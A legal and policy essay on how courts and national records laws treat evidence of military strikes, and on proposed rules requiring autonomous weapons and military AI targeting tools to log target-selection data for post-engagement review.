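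In *Case of Ukraine and the Netherlands v. Russia* (2025), the European Court of Human Rights went further than it had in the Georgian case. It held that people affected by Russian military attacks across Ukraine from 2014 to 2022 were within Russia's jurisdiction, because Russia had planned the attacks over years to take territory, and such planning was "wholly at odds with any notion of chaos". The court could therefore rule on the attacks themselves, and it found a pattern of indiscriminate and disproportionate strikes. Its reasoning doesn't obviously cover a single drone strike in a country the attacker doesn't want to control. Such a strike looks more like the one in Banković, although the attacker might still have to investigate it under the Kunduz reasoning.

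### When only one side has the evidence

A claimant who lost relatives in an air strike usually has photographs, witnesses and perhaps bomb fragments, while the attacker has the orders, the intelligence and the video. Courts deal with this imbalance partly through adverse inference, drawing a conclusion against a party because it fails to produce evidence only it holds.

The claimant must first provide enough evidence to make the allegation credible. The court then considers who could prove or disprove the rest, and asks that party for the material. If the party refuses, the court examines its reasons, which may include a real need for secrecy. If the reasons are poor, the court may infer that the material would not have helped the party that withheld it. Such an inference seldom proves a case by itself. The court adds it to the other evidence and decides whether together they meet the standard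 of proof, which in Strasbourg is "beyond reasonable doubt".

The classic authority is the Corfu Channel case, which the International Court of Justice (ICJ) decided in 1949. In 1946, mines in Albanian waters had struck two British destroyers and killed more than forty sailors. Britain could not directly prove who laid the mines or that Albania knew of them. The ICJ held that Albania's control of its waters did not shift the burden of proof, but because that control made direct proof almost impossible, Britain could rely more freely on inferences, provided they left no room for reasonable doubt. Albania had watched the channel closely, and experts found that its lookouts would have noticed anyone laying mines. The court concluded that Albania must have known about the mines and had failed to warn the ships.

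In the same case Britain, citing secrecy, refused to give the ICJ naval orders that might have shown whether the warships' passage on the day they hit the mines was meant as a threat. The judges declined to draw any conclusion from the refusal beyond what the ships' conduct supported. The ICJ was similarly cautious in 2007, in Bosnia's genocide case against Serbia. It did not order Serbia to hand over unedited minutes of its defence council, and said only that it had noted Bosnia's suggestion that the court could draw its own conclusions.

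The European Court of Human Rights has been tougher. In Akkum v Turkey (2005), which concerned the killing of three people during a military operation in 1992, it held that a government that withholds crucial documents must either show conclusively why they could not support the allegations or give a convincing explanation of what happened. Otherwise, the court may find that the government breached the right to life.

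In Benzer v Turkey (2013), the government did not submit relevant flight logs to the European Court of Human Rights. Explosions had killed more than thirty people in two Kurdish villages in 1994. Survivors said that aircraft had bombed the villages, while the government blamed the PKK, a Kurdish armed group. The logs recorded military flights to the area that day, and the court saw them only because the relatives' lawyers submitted them. It found that Turkey had bombed the villages and had also breached Article 38 of the Convention, which obliges states to give the court what it needs to examine a case.

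Russia breached Article 38 in the Georgian case as well. It refused to hand over its combat reports, which it called state secrets, even though the judges had offered to accept extracts without the confidential parts.

In the Ukrainian case, Russia stopped participating and gave no account of its military decisions. The European Court of Human Rights noted this, but based its finding that Russia had planned the operations on extensive evidence of troop deployments, orders and weapons deliveries. The case also covered Malaysia Airlines flight MH17, which a Russian-supplied missile shot down over eastern Ukraine in July 2014, killing 298 people. International investigators asked Russia for raw radar data that October. They received part of it in a readable format almost three years later, and never received the original satellite images that Russia had cited to blame Ukraine.

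The judges held Russia responsible for the deaths and for obstructing the investigation, even though it had withheld records. But the investigators had to suspend their work in 2023 without completing their inquiry into the missile's crew and the crew's superiors, because any new evidence was in Russia. Withholding records therefore probably helped individuals avoid trial.

### Orders to preserve evidence

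Courts draw adverse inferences after evidence has gone missing, but the ICJ can also act beforehand by ordering provisional measures while a case is pending. Since 2001 it has held that such orders are binding. In 1996 it told Cameroon and Nigeria to conserve evidence in the border area they were fighting over. In January 2020 it ordered Myanmar to prevent the destruction of evidence related to the alleged genocide of the Rohingya and to report regularly on compliance. It made a similar order against Syria in 2023 over alleged torture. In January 2024, by fifteen votes to two, it ordered Israel to preserve evidence related to alleged acts of genocide in Gaza.

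These orders do not list types of record, but their wording is broad enough to cover a targeting program's logs, software versions and target lists, if they relate to the alleged acts. A state whose system overwrites its memory every week would be destroying evidence if it let the overwriting continue after such an order, even if no official deleted anything by hand. However, the orders do not require states to create records, so a state whose system saves no data would have nothing to preserve.

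### Israel's requirement of a review after each strike

The Israeli Supreme Court came closer to requiring evidence in advance. In December 2006 it ruled on the army's policy of killing suspected militants in the West Bank and Gaza, in a case brought by the Public Committee Against Torture in Israel. Aharon Barak, the court's recently retired president, held in the main opinion that such killings could be lawful in some cases and unlawful in others.

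The army needs well-verified information about the target's identity and activities before it attacks a civilian suspected of taking a direct part in hostilities. It must arrest the person instead if it can do so without excessive risk, and the expected harm to bystanders must be proportionate. After the attack, an independent investigation must examine whether the army identified the right person and how the attack unfolded. In suitable cases the state should compensate innocent victims.

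Under this ruling, the attack itself triggers the review, whereas under the laws of war an allegation or suspicion triggers the duty to investigate. Barak did not prescribe any form of record, but an army that expects to defend every identification has good reason to keep the intelligence behind it. The ruling binds only Israel and concerns attacks on particular suspects, not ordinary combat. Its effect also depends on how Israel applies it. In 2002, Israel killed the Hamas commander Salah Shehadeh with a one-ton bomb that also killed at least a dozen civilians. The commission that Israel set up to examine the attack did not report until 2011, when it blamed faulty intelligence and found no crime.

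### A weapon that keeps no log

Suppose an army launches a drone that searches an area for military vehicles, selects a van and destroys it, killing a family. The explosion also destroys the drone, which had transmitted no data. The army can show who launched it and on what orders, but nobody can find out what its sensors detected or why its software classified the van as a target.

Relatives could argue that the army had already breached its duty to investigate when it bought the drone. An investigation must be capable of establishing whether the force was justified, and this weapon made that impossible. The Kunduz investigation held up in court despite its flaws because there were recordings that nobody could alter. Without them, the prosecutor would have had little except the word of the colonel and his staff. With the drone, there would not even be a witness to how the target was identified.

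The best precedent for this argument is Kurt v Turkey (1998), a detention case. The European Court of Human Rights held that failing to record the date, time and place of a person's detention, the reasons for it and the officer responsible was incompatible with the right to liberty. The missing record was itself part of the breach, even though the authorities had destroyed nothing. The relatives would argue that the state's duty to record should also cover the people its autonomous systems kill.

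The army has several answers. The duty to investigate requires reasonable steps to secure evidence, which most naturally means evidence that exists. Guards in a police station can fill in a register far more easily than a small drone can send data through enemy jamming, and a transmission may reveal the position of the people who launched it. Other evidence may also be enough, since investigators can study the launch orders, test results and intelligence about the area, and run the same software on images of similar vans. In the Kunduz case, the European Court of Human Rights accepted Germany's lack of an accurate death toll because conditions made a count impractical and the number did not affect the colonel's liability.

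These answers are strong for a cheap munition that cannot carry or transmit more data, but weak for a large aircraft that already sends video to its base, where saving the data would cost little. Strasbourg case law would most easily support finding a breach where logging was practical and no other evidence could show how the weapon verified its target. Even then, the judges would have to extend a duty to secure evidence into a duty to design equipment that produces it.

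The missing log could also count against the army when a court decides whether the attack itself was lawful. A normal adverse inference fits this situation badly because it assumes that a party is hiding something damaging, and nobody knows what a log that never existed would have contained. The inference is more reasonable if the weapon came with a recorder and someone switched it off. The Akkum approach might help the relatives more, since it puts pressure on the state to explain the deaths convincingly, which the army in this example cannot do. But the judges developed that approach for places under the state's control and for documents that it withheld. To apply it here, they would have to accept that exclusive control of the machine is enough.

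The missing log could help relatives win a case against the state, but in a criminal trial it would favour the defence, because a commander who trusted a well-tested weapon can say that nothing suggested it would attack a family.

No court appears to have decided whether fielding a weapon without a log breaches the duty to investigate, or whether the lack of a log counts against the state. The first case to raise either question may depend heavily on procurement papers. If engineers proposed a recorder and the army rejected it because the battery could not power it, judges would probably be sympathetic to the state. They would be much less sympathetic if the papers showed that officials had worried about what investigators might find on the recorder.

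## National records laws and military orders

The procurement papers that might decide such a case exist only if officials wrote and kept them, and domestic law usually governs both. National rules are also stricter than the international ones. A records statute applies whether or not anyone has alleged a crime, and it places the duty on a particular office-holder. A military order binds the staff officer who has to write the entry, and disobeying it can be an offence.

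Most of these statutes, however, protect only documents that already exist. Among the United States, the United Kingdom, Australia and the Netherlands, only the United States has a general statute that plainly requires officials to document their decisions. In the other three, the duty to record information about a strike comes mainly from military rules.

### The United States

The Federal Records Act is the usual name for several chapters of title 44 of the US Code, and its central duty dates from 1950. Section 3101, which appears in the National Archives' *Records Management by Federal Agencies*, requires the head of each federal agency to "make and preserve records" that adequately document the agency's decisions, procedures and essential transactions. The records must also supply the information needed to protect the rights of people whom the agency's activities directly affect, such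 as a family whose house a US aircraft has bombed. The section does not exclude foreigners or combat, and it does not define how much documentation is adequate.

The National Archives oversees federal records. Its *Guidance on Applying the Federal Records Act to Artificial Intelligence Materials* (2026) states that agencies must document substantive decisions that officials reach orally, and must make proper scrutiny by Congress possible. If a commander approves a strike by telephone, someone therefore has to note the approval. It is less clear whether the note must include the reason. Agencies must document how they formulate "basic policies and decisions", but one air strike among thousands may not be a basic decision.

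Under Section 3301, information is a record if an agency made or received it in the course of its business and either preserved it or had good reason to. A deleted email can therefore still be a record if it should have been kept as evidence of what the agency did. If the agency disagrees, the Archivist, who heads the National Archives, makes the final decision. According to the National Archives' *Disposal of Records*, an agency may destroy records only under a schedule that the Archivist has approved after public notice and comment, or under one of a few exceptions.

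One exception, section 3311, applies when the United States is at war with another nation or expects a foreign power to attack soon. An agency head may then authorise the destruction of records at a base, on a ship or in another depository outside the continental United States. Keeping the records must be harmful to US interests, or they must occupy space the forces urgently need and have too little value to justify keeping. Within six months, the official who directed the destruction must report to the Archivist in writing what kind of records they were, and when and where they were destroyed.

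The clause suits a crew that burns its papers before an enemy boards the ship, but it is a poor fit for a drone that wipes its own memory when it loses contact. A drone might count as a "depository", but an agency head must authorise the destruction, and the text does not specify whether approving a software design in advance is enough. A campaign against an armed group may also not involve the "nation" or "foreign power" that the clause requires. If the clause did not apply and the memory held records, the force would need a disposal schedule that covered the wipe.

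Section 2911 of the U.S. Code's title on *Public Printing and Documents* requires an official who sends a record from an unofficial messaging account to copy it to an official account at the time or forward it there within 20 days. An intentional violation is grounds for discipline, but the disciplinary provisions that the section relies on cover civilian employees, so the Pentagon has to rely on its own rules and military law to discipline troops.

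The Pentagon's main rule on records, the *DoD Records Management Program* (2015), requires them to be kept "in wartime and peacetime". Commanders of combatant commands, the headquarters that run operations in a region, are responsible for operational records, including orders, situation reports and intelligence summaries from the planning or conduct of a campaign. While planning an operation, they must decide who owns and manages its records. Officials must also consider record-keeping when they buy or develop an information system, which in principle includes targeting software.

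The Pentagon used to test records-management software against its own technical standard. According to the Joint Interoperability Test Command's *Records Management* page, by July 2025 the Pentagon had cancelled the standard in favour of a new manual and the command had ended its testing programme.

Enforcement stays mostly within the executive branch. An agency head who learns of unlawful destruction must notify the Archivist and, with the Archivist's help, ask the Attorney General to recover any removed records. If the agency head fails to act or seems to be involved, the Archivist must make the request and notify Congress. The Supreme Court held in Kissinger v Reporters Committee (1980) that the Act gives private people no right to sue for the return of records.

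Wilfully and unlawfully destroying a federal record can bring up to three years in prison, and military law contains a similar offence. The Federal Records Act has no penalty for failing to create a record. A soldier who neglects a specific duty to keep a log can be charged with dereliction, but only if an order clearly assigned that duty to them.

### American rules on reporting harm

According to the Pentagon's Office of Inspector General, a 2020 directive on the laws of war requires combatant commanders to report every "reportable incident" quickly to the defence secretary, the chairman of the Joint Chiefs of Staff and the military departments concerned. An incident is reportable if a commander or other responsible official judges, on credible information, that it may involve a violation. An allegation that the unit dismisses as not credible may therefore never go up the chain of command.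 Congress's audit office, GAO, found that US Africa Command was using an outdated definition of a reportable incident and might not learn of every allegation it had to forward.

The second rule, in the Department of Defense's *Civilian Harm Mitigation and Response* (2023), applies even if nobody suspects a crime. Commands must "conduct, document, and archive" assessments of civilian harm that may have resulted from their operations. To support these assessments, they must collect and archive accurate data about the operations "to the greatest extent practicable". Secrecy does not excuse commands from these duties, but detention operations are exempt. No other general US military rule comes so close to the routine recording that the Geneva Academy and the ICRC recommend.

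The Pentagon can also easily withdraw the instruction. The instruction states that neither treaties nor customary law require its contents, and it gives nobody a right to enforce it. Congress requires the Pentagon to have a policy on civilian casualties but leaves most of the detail to the department.

Both rules were still in force in mid-2026. A June memo, the Department of War's *Credible Information for Public Communications Regarding Casualty and Fatality Figures* (2026), cites them as current, and the department's official list, *DoW Instructions*, still included the civilian-harm instruction at the end of August. But few people remained to carry out that instruction. According to Defense One's *Senior officers advised Hegseth to keep civilian-protection program. He axed it anyway* (2026), the number of people working on civilian harm had fallen from just under 200 to about two dozen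 by the start of the Iran campaign, and the command running that campaign had kept one of its 16. The command's leaders had warned that cuts would increase the risk of misidentifying targets.

In May 2026 the DoD Office of Inspector General (2026) concluded that the department might not be complying with its own instruction. It recommended a plan to comply with federal law, but the Pentagon's policy chief disagreed that one was needed. Defense One reports that he had proposed in April to restore the programme with 70 full-time staff. The duty to document civilian harm formally remained in force throughout the campaign, but the department had cut the staff and the data platform that would have held their work.

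### The United Kingdom

The Public Records Act 1958 requires those responsible for public records to select the ones worth keeping permanently and look after them, but it does not require anyone to create records. The Keeper of Public Records, who heads the National Archives in London, guides and supervises this work. Selected records go to the archives, normally within 20 years, and departments destroy or otherwise dispose of the rest. The Act covers Crown-owned information in any medium, including records "of, or held in" government departments.

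The 1958 Act has no criminal penalty either, but other statutes punish destruction in particular circumstances. The Freedom of Information Act 2000 makes it an offence to destroy requested information in order to prevent its release. The Inquiries Act 2005 protects evidence during a public inquiry. An official who destroys a strike report before anyone has asked about it may face no more than workplace discipline.

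Service orders require units to create records where national records laws do not. Royal Air Force squadrons keep an operations record book on a standard form, ships keep logs, and army units on operations keep records that descend from the war diaries of the First World War. The army introduced those diaries so that historians could write an accurate account and the army could learn from its campaigns. Such records can also help an investigator, but a unit can write an adequate entry about a day's bombing without explaining why it chose to hit a particular house. The target folders that British policy required for planned strikes are more useful for finding that out.

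Military law gives these orders some force. Under the Armed Forces Act 2006, a member of the forces who has a duty to make a record and fails to do so, intending to deceive, can go to prison for up to two years. Failing to make a record is rarely a crime in itself. The offence requires a duty to record, so it would cover an operator who switches off a weapon's recorder to hide a mistake only if an order required the operator to keep it running.

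### Australia

Devitt and colleagues refer to laws that require Australia's defence department to record its decision-making. They cite the Archives Act 1983 when discussing accountability, and their list of national laws that might apply to military AI also includes the Public Governance, Performance and Accountability Act 2013. The two statutes impose different duties, and neither clearly requires a record of an individual strike.

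The Archives Act mainly forbids people to destroy, dispose of, damage or alter Commonwealth records, meaning records the federal government owns. Exceptions apply if another law requires the disposal, the National Archives of Australia permits it, or it follows "normal administrative practice", such as throwing away rough notes. The maximum penalty is 20 penalty units, which was A$6,600 at the rate set in 2024. The Act can therefore explain a requirement to keep records of decisions, but it contains no general duty to create them.

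The 2013 Act requires the senior official in charge of a federal body, who in Defence is the department's secretary, to ensure that records "properly record and explain" how well the body achieves its purposes. The provision supports annual performance statements, so Defence could probably satisfy it with overall figures, although an auditor could argue that a targeting system's error rate is part of Defence's performance. The "legislative requirements" therefore most plausibly refer to both Acts, with the 2013 Act as a general reason to create records and the Archives Act as the reason to keep them.

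The duty to describe a particular operation comes from Defence's own orders. The secretary and the chief of the defence force issue Defence Instructions under the Defence Act 1903, and army units on operations have long kept commanders' diaries. A soldier who disobeys a general order can receive up to 12 months in prison under the Defence Force Discipline Act 1982, a heavier penalty than the Archives Act sets for destroying the finished record.

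### The Netherlands

Dutch forces must report every use of force up the chain of command, and the public prosecutor receives a copy of the after-action report even when the unit believes that everything went well. The prosecutor is a civilian who works with a specialised court in Arnhem and can have the military police investigate. Under the American directive on the laws of war, someone in the chain of command must judge that a violation is possible before a report is required.

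The prosecutor still depends on what the forces hand over. In April 2004 an Iraqi man, Azhar Sabah Jaloud, died when troops fired on a car at a checkpoint under Dutch command. In Jaloud v Netherlands (2014), the European Court of Human Rights found the investigation inadequate, partly because a list of the Iraqi personnel who had fired existed but never reached the Dutch judges who reviewed the case.

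In a coalition, a state's records may be incomplete because it relies on an ally's intelligence. In June 2015 Dutch F-16s bombed an Islamic State bomb factory in Hawija, Iraq, setting off explosions that killed at least 70 people. The Dutch prosecution service examined the strike and brought no charges. The Dutch had relied heavily on American intelligence, and they can explain the choice of a target in a report only as far as the ally has shared its reasons. If an ally's software proposes the target, the Dutch may not have access to the software's data.

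The Archives Act 1995 applies to documents that public bodies already hold. Those bodies must keep the documents in good, orderly and accessible condition, and may destroy them only when an official selection list allows it. In 2021, Parliament received a bill to replace the Act.

### The four systems compared

| | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Must someone create a record? | Yes, by statute, for agency decisions | Not under the 1958 Act; service orders require operational records | By statute for overall performance; by orders for operations | Not under the Archives Act; military rules require a report after every use of force |
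| What counts as a record? | Information that an agency makes or receives, and keeps or ought to keep | Information in any medium that belongs to the Crown | Any document or object that someone keeps for its information or associations, if the Commonwealth owns it | Documents in any form that a public body makes or receives and that by nature belong with it |
| Who may destroy it, and when? | The agency, when an approved schedule allows; overseas in wartime, on an agency head's authority | The department, after a review under the Keeper's guidance | The agency, with the archives' permission, under another law or as normal administrative practice | The public body, when a selection list allows |
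| What is the penalty? | Up to three years in prison for wilful unlawful destruction | None in the 1958 Act; up to two years for service personnel who omit a required record in order to deceive | A fine for unlawful destruction; up to 12 months in prison for breaking a general order | Criminal penalties for officials who deliberately destroy documents in their care; discipline for breaking orders |
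| Who can enforce? | The Archivist, through the Attorney General; prosecutors; commanders | The Keeper supervises but does not punish; prosecutors; commanders | Prosecutors; commanders | An inspectorate supervises but cannot impose fines; prosecutors; commanders |

American law has the strongest requirements for creating records, but its enforcement depends on officials who serve the same president as the defence secretary. The Dutch reporting rule covers less material, but requires it to be sent to someone outside the armed forces. Relatives can also follow up on a report, because Dutch law lets them ask a court to order a prosecution. Jaloud's father did so before he applied to the European Court of Human Rights. A bereaved family cannot easily use a records statute in any of the four countries to make the armed forces document their next strike.

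### Whether machine data are records

All four laws cover electronic information, so data are not excluded merely because a machine produced them. It is harder to determine whether someone kept the data as information, or should have, and whether the state owns them. The memo that the National Archives sent to US records officers on 21 August 2026 gives federal agencies detailed answers, but it covers office tasks such as drafting and summarising and does not mention targeting. The other three countries' statutes do not mention AI, so the answers there have to come from general definitions.

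| Data | United States | United Kingdom | Australia | Netherlands |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Confidence score that the system saves | Yes, if staff use it officially | Yes, if the Crown owns it | Yes, if the Commonwealth owns it | Probably |
| Confidence score that the system discards | Arguable | No clear answer | No | No clear answer |
| Model weights | Yes for a model built for the agency; probably not for an unmodified commercial one | No clear answer | Only if the Commonwealth owns them | No clear answer |
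| Operator's prompt | Yes, if the agency saves it and staff use it officially | Probably, once saved | Probably, once saved | Probably, once saved |
| Log on a contractor's server | Depends on the contractor's role and on whether the agency captures it | Depends on whether it belongs to the Crown | Only if the Commonwealth owns it | No clear answer |

Suppose a classifier, a program that sorts images into categories, gives a vehicle a confidence score of 0.87 for "missile launcher", and an analyst then nominates the vehicle as a target. In the United States, the saved score is likely to be a record because the analyst relied on it to make a decision. But according to the National Archives, agencies can destroy an "intermediary" record, one that they use to create a later record, as soon as the later one exists. If the nomination counts as the later record, the agency could delete the score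 the same day. However, the disposal schedule behind this rule excludes material that provides evidence of decision-making, which arguably includes a score that was decisive.

Australian law is the clearest on scores that the program never saves. It defines a record as something that a person or body keeps or has kept, so a number that disappears when the calculation ends is not a record. American law is more open to argument because its definition includes information "created" in digital form and covers anything "appropriate for preservation". The Pentagon's own definition also mentions "analysis" from wartime operations. However, the guidance lists outputs as records only if an agency captures and saves them. A critic would have a stronger case relying on the duty to create records, and could argue that a file which omits the main reason for a strike does not adequately document the decision.

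A model's weights are the numbers that training adjusts and that determine how the model turns an input into an output. To rerun a decision, a reviewer needs the exact version in use that day. The National Archives treats AI software as a federal record if an agency creates it, pays a contractor to create it, or modifies a commercial product so much that the code is unique. An image classifier built for the Pentagon would be a federal record, so staff could not delete an old version without authority. The rule would not cover an unmodified commercial language model, even if both models had contributed to choosing the same target.

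The guidance mentions algorithms, models and code, but not weights. Retraining a commercial model on military images changes its weights but may not change its code, and it is unclear from the guidance whether such retraining counts as a significant modification. The rules for training data are clearer. Copies of agency records used for training are probably records, and the general schedules do not yet authorise anyone to destroy collections kept only for training. Data that the agency must return to the vendor are not records.

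In Australia, whether a model is a Commonwealth record depends on who owns it. A licensed model that runs on Defence's own computers still belongs to its vendor, so it is not a Commonwealth record. The British provision refers to records belonging to the Crown, so its phrase "held in" a department may not cover such a model either. It is also uncertain whether a model's weights convey information in the sense of the 1958 Act or are simply part of a machine.

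An analyst might ask a language model which of three buildings is most likely to be a command post. Under the American guidance, the question is likely to be a record if the agency captures it in its own system and staff circulate it or use it for official purposes, but not if someone saves it purely for personal convenience. An exchange is also probably not a record if, as in one of the guidance's examples, an employee questions an AI tool while researching a paper, then changes the subject and never uses the answers.

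The same reasoning would exclude the analyst's questions about two buildings the staff never attacked. Yet an investigator could use those questions to learn what alternatives the analyst considered and whether the model gave inconsistent answers. An agency can avoid the problem by ordering staff to keep all such prompts. The National Archives gives the example of an agency that keeps the prompts its staff use to search for documents in freedom-of-information cases, because it may later have to explain the search in a sworn declaration.

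The American texts differ on whether a log on a contractor's server is a record. An agency has not necessarily "received" information that a commercial AI service merely retains, unless the agency downloads or otherwise captures it. Even a log in the agency's own AI system does not become a record just because the system retains it, though it does if, for example, security staff capture it for an investigation. Applied to an air strike, this rule would protect the log only once someone had started to investigate, and the system might have overwritten it by then.

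The guidance also covers information that contractors create on an agency's behalf. The Pentagon's instruction goes further and covers information that a third party manages for the department. If a contractor runs a defence programme, the contract must require delivery of all the data needed to document the programme adequately. A company that operates a targeting service for the Pentagon should therefore have to hand over its logs. It is much less certain whether the rules cover a commercial chatbot that an analyst consults in passing.

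The contract matters even more under British and Australian law, because a log that belongs to the company is unlikely to be a public record. The Dutch Act covers documents that a public body makes or receives, but does not settle whether a company's automatic log is one of them. A defence ministry can remove most of the doubt by buying ownership of the logs and specifying how long the company must keep them. Unless a special rule for military AI requires these terms, an official who leaves them out has probably not broken the general records law in Britain, Australia or the Netherlands.

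## Rules on logging for autonomous weapons and military AI

General records laws don't make clear whether a targeting program's data count as records. Governments could settle this with specific rules for military AI. Several already have rules that use words such as "auditable" and "traceable", but these words mostly concern how engineers build and test a system. Training data and test reports can show an auditor that a drone usually recognises trucks correctly, but the auditor needs a log of the engagement to find out why the drone attacked a particular van. No American or British policy in force, and no NATO commitment, plainly requires such a log. The clearest wording is in bills that US senators introduced in June 2026.

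### The Pentagon's directive on autonomy

The Pentagon's main policy on autonomous weapons is Directive 3000.09, which it first issued in 2012 and rewrote in January 2023. The directive requires weapon designs that let commanders and operators exercise "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force". It also has senior officials review most new autonomous weapons before formal development and again before troops receive them.

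The directive also requires technologies and data sources that are "transparent to, auditable by, and explainable by relevant personnel". This requirement becomes stricter as the potential damage from an unintended attack increases. AI in weapons must also follow the Pentagon's 2020 ethical principles, which call for "transparent and auditable methodologies, data sources, and design procedure and documentation". A manufacturer could meet both requirements by keeping good engineering files, even if the weapon saves no data in flight. The directive applies the word "auditable" to technologies and data sources and does not mention individual attacks, though a critic might argue that nobody can audit a weapon whose actions leave no record.

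After the main operational tests, staff must keep collecting data from the system and test any later changes to it. Some of the data may come from real attacks. But testers mainly want to know whether the weapon still performs as it should, and a sample of flights may be enough for that, even if it leaves out a flight that killed civilians.

The directive binds the Pentagon and the armed services, but the department can rewrite it without a vote in Congress. It gives outsiders no right to information. Because it concerns weapons, it does not clearly apply to software that only ranks targets for a staff officer. A House Armed Services Committee defence bill would direct the Pentagon to extend the directive to mission planning, according to Air & Space Forces Magazine's *Congress Wants Controls on How AI is Used for Targeting and Planning*. Bryan Clark of the Hudson Institute, a think tank,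 called this a "big change". The Arms Control Association's *U.S. Senate Panel Approves AI, Autonomous Weapons Rules* (July/August 2026) still treated the 2023 directive as current.

### The Senate committee's records clause

A US Senate bill would require autonomous weapons and military AI to "maintain records of target selection data and logic", according to the Arms Control Association. The bill is the Senate Armed Services Committee's version of the National Defense Authorization Act for fiscal 2027, the annual act that sets military policy and authorises spending. The committee voted 18 to 9 on 10 June 2026 to send it to the full Senate, according to the Congressional Research Service's *FY2027 NDAA*.

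Most of the committee's language on AI follows the *Responsible Artificial Intelligence Defense Act of 2026*, a bill by Democratic senators Chris Coons and Jack Reed that the committee's Republican majority accepted. That bill deals mainly with reviews, testing and monitoring. The records clause probably comes from Mark Kelly, another Democrat. *Sen. Kelly amendment in defense bill would ensure ‘ultimate human responsibility’* (O'Shaughnessy and Oyer, 2026) reports that he added a provision on human authority over lethal force. The Arms Control Association notes that the committee used substantial portions of Kelly's bill, and the design requirements it lists match that bill almost item by item.

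Kelly's bill, the *Ultimate Human Responsibility in Defense Systems Act of 2026*, requires the defence secretary to ensure that each system "maintains records of relevant target selection data, decision logic, and human operator actions". The records must be "sufficient to enable post-engagement review" of whether the system met the bill's requirements, one of which is that commanders and operators can ensure compliance with the law of armed conflict. A reviewer could therefore use the records to examine whether an attack was lawful, as well as whether the system worked.

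The wording covers the engagement itself, which the 2023 directive does not clearly cover. It also applies to any "artificial intelligence capability" that the Pentagon develops, acquires or operates, so it should cover a program that recommends a building to a human commander. If such a clause had applied before the Minab strike, and software had helped to choose the school, the Pentagon would have needed a very good reason for having no record of the software's role.

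The bill does not define "decision logic". The phrase could mean the software version and the rules or thresholds that engineers set, which are easy to save, or it could mean the processing behind a particular choice of target. A neural network contains no list of readable rules, so a contractor would have a strong incentive to adopt the narrower meaning. The Arms Control Association's summary mentions only data and logic, so it is unclear whether the committee kept Kelly's reference to operators' actions. Without those actions, a log might show what a program recommended but not how long the officer looked at the recommendation before accepting it.

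All of Kelly's design requirements apply "to the maximum extent practicable". France relied on a similar limit in Protocol V to exempt its infantry weapons, and the Pentagon could likewise decide that logging is impracticable on an entire class of small drones. The bill sets no retention period and no penalty for a missing log. But once a log existed, the Federal Records Act would probably prevent staff from deleting it without an approved schedule.

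Adam Schiff, also a Democratic senator, proposed a stricter version in the *Human Authority in Lethal Operations Act of 2026*. It would require "the creation and ongoing maintenance" of similar records, without the exception for what is impracticable. The Pentagon would have to identify an accountable commander for each engagement or class of engagements, and the records would have to cover that commander's actions. A drone that lost contact with its operators could attack only targets that an authorised person had already chosen. This would remove the hardest case for an investigator, in which a weapon selects its own target while out of contact and is then destroyed along with its memory.

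Schiff's bill is narrower than Kelly's in one respect, because it applies to autonomous and semi-autonomous weapon systems that use AI. Its definition of semi-autonomous systems includes those that find or prioritise targets for an operator, but lawyers could argue over whether a planning program on an office computer is part of a "weapon system". Kelly's bill avoids that argument by using the term "artificial intelligence capability".

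Exemptions from the records clause could matter as much as the clause itself. The Coons–Reed bill exempts several categories from its main requirements, including mines and some operator-supervised defensive systems that shoot at incoming missiles or vehicles. A weapon that no human continuously monitors can also be exempt if the defence secretary finds it safer and more reliable than the supervised alternatives and notifies Congress's defence committees, and none of them objects within 30 days. If Congress applied the same exemptions to the records clause, it might not cover the weapons whose logs would be the only evidence of what happened.

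### The incident repository

The committee also proposed a repository for system failures, unintended behaviour and near misses. Kelly's bill describes how one might work. Staff would have to report cases in which a system selected a target contrary to the commander's intent or the rules of engagement, even if nobody fired. Analysts would look for patterns and send lessons to the rest of the department, and the defence committees would receive a classified briefing at least twice a year.

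Such a repository could reveal that the same software had mistaken buses for missile launchers on three different bases, which separate investigations might miss. But it would contain only problems that someone had recognised. If a commander relies on old intelligence and targets a building that is actually a school, a missile that hits it has not malfunctioned or departed from the commander's intent. Staff might see no reason to file a report, so an investigator would still need the ordinary engagement log.

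The repository would also serve a different purpose from a prosecution. Kelly's bill directs the Pentagon to model it on aviation safety reporting, which aims to find hazards. In American civil aviation, pilots can report their own mistakes largely in confidence, because they would otherwise report far fewer of them. If prosecutors searched the repository for suspects, it might soon contain very little.

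### What happened to the clause

The House passed its own defence bill on 22 July. On 8 December, the leaders of the Senate committee released what they described as negotiated language (Senate Armed Services Committee, 2026). Aviation Week's *NDAA Proposal Authorizes $1.15T Top Line, Differences Remain* (2026) reports that both chambers released versions that day.

The announcement does not list the bill's provisions, and it is unclear whether the records clause and the repository survived. In the U.S. House of Representatives' *Michael D. Rogers National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year 2027* (2026), no section heading in the procurement or research titles refers to records of autonomous engagements, but a later title could contain a clause on AI. An earlier House subcommittee text, the House Armed Services Committee's *H.R. 8800—National Defense Authorization Act for Fiscal Year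 2027*, put a programme for reporting AI incidents in Title XV.

### Britain

Britain's Ministry of Defence set out its AI principles in a June 2022 policy, *Ambitious, Safe, Responsible*. One requires relevant people to appropriately understand AI systems and their outputs, "with mechanisms to enable this understanding made an explicit part of system design". Another requires clear human responsibility throughout a system's life. The reference to outputs makes the first principle broader than the American language about design documents, because a target recommendation is an output. But an operator can understand a recommendation on the screen without anyone saving it.

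The ministry turned the principles into instructions in JSP 936, which it published in November 2024. A JSP, or joint service publication, is an internal rulebook whose "directive" part sets out what the ministry's staff must do. JSP 936 makes senior officials answerable for responsible AI in their organisations and requires teams to assess ethical risks and gather evidence that a system is dependable. It covers a system's whole life, including its use, but relies mainly on this kind of evidence, known as assurance. It largely leaves each programme to decide what an engagement log contains.

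JSP 936 binds the ministry and the armed forces, and applies to contractors mainly through their contracts. It is not a statute, so the ministry can amend it without Parliament. Its practical value to an investigator may lie in the assurance file, although the file could not replace images of the system's targets. If the file identified a risk that the system would confuse civilian trucks with military ones, and the programme still chose not to save those images, the investigator would know whom to question.

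### NATO and the Political Declaration

NATO members adopted six principles for responsible military AI in October 2021. Under the explainability and traceability principle, AI applications will be "appropriately understandable and transparent, including through the use of review methodologies, sources, and procedures". The principle also mentions verification and validation by NATO or its members. The principles are political commitments, so a government that ignores them does not breach a treaty.

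A common NATO rule on logs would be useful because allies rely on each other's intelligence, as the Dutch did at Hawija. If an American program recommends a target to a Dutch pilot's headquarters, the most useful rule would oblige the United States to give the Dutch the relevant log, which NATO's principles do not require.

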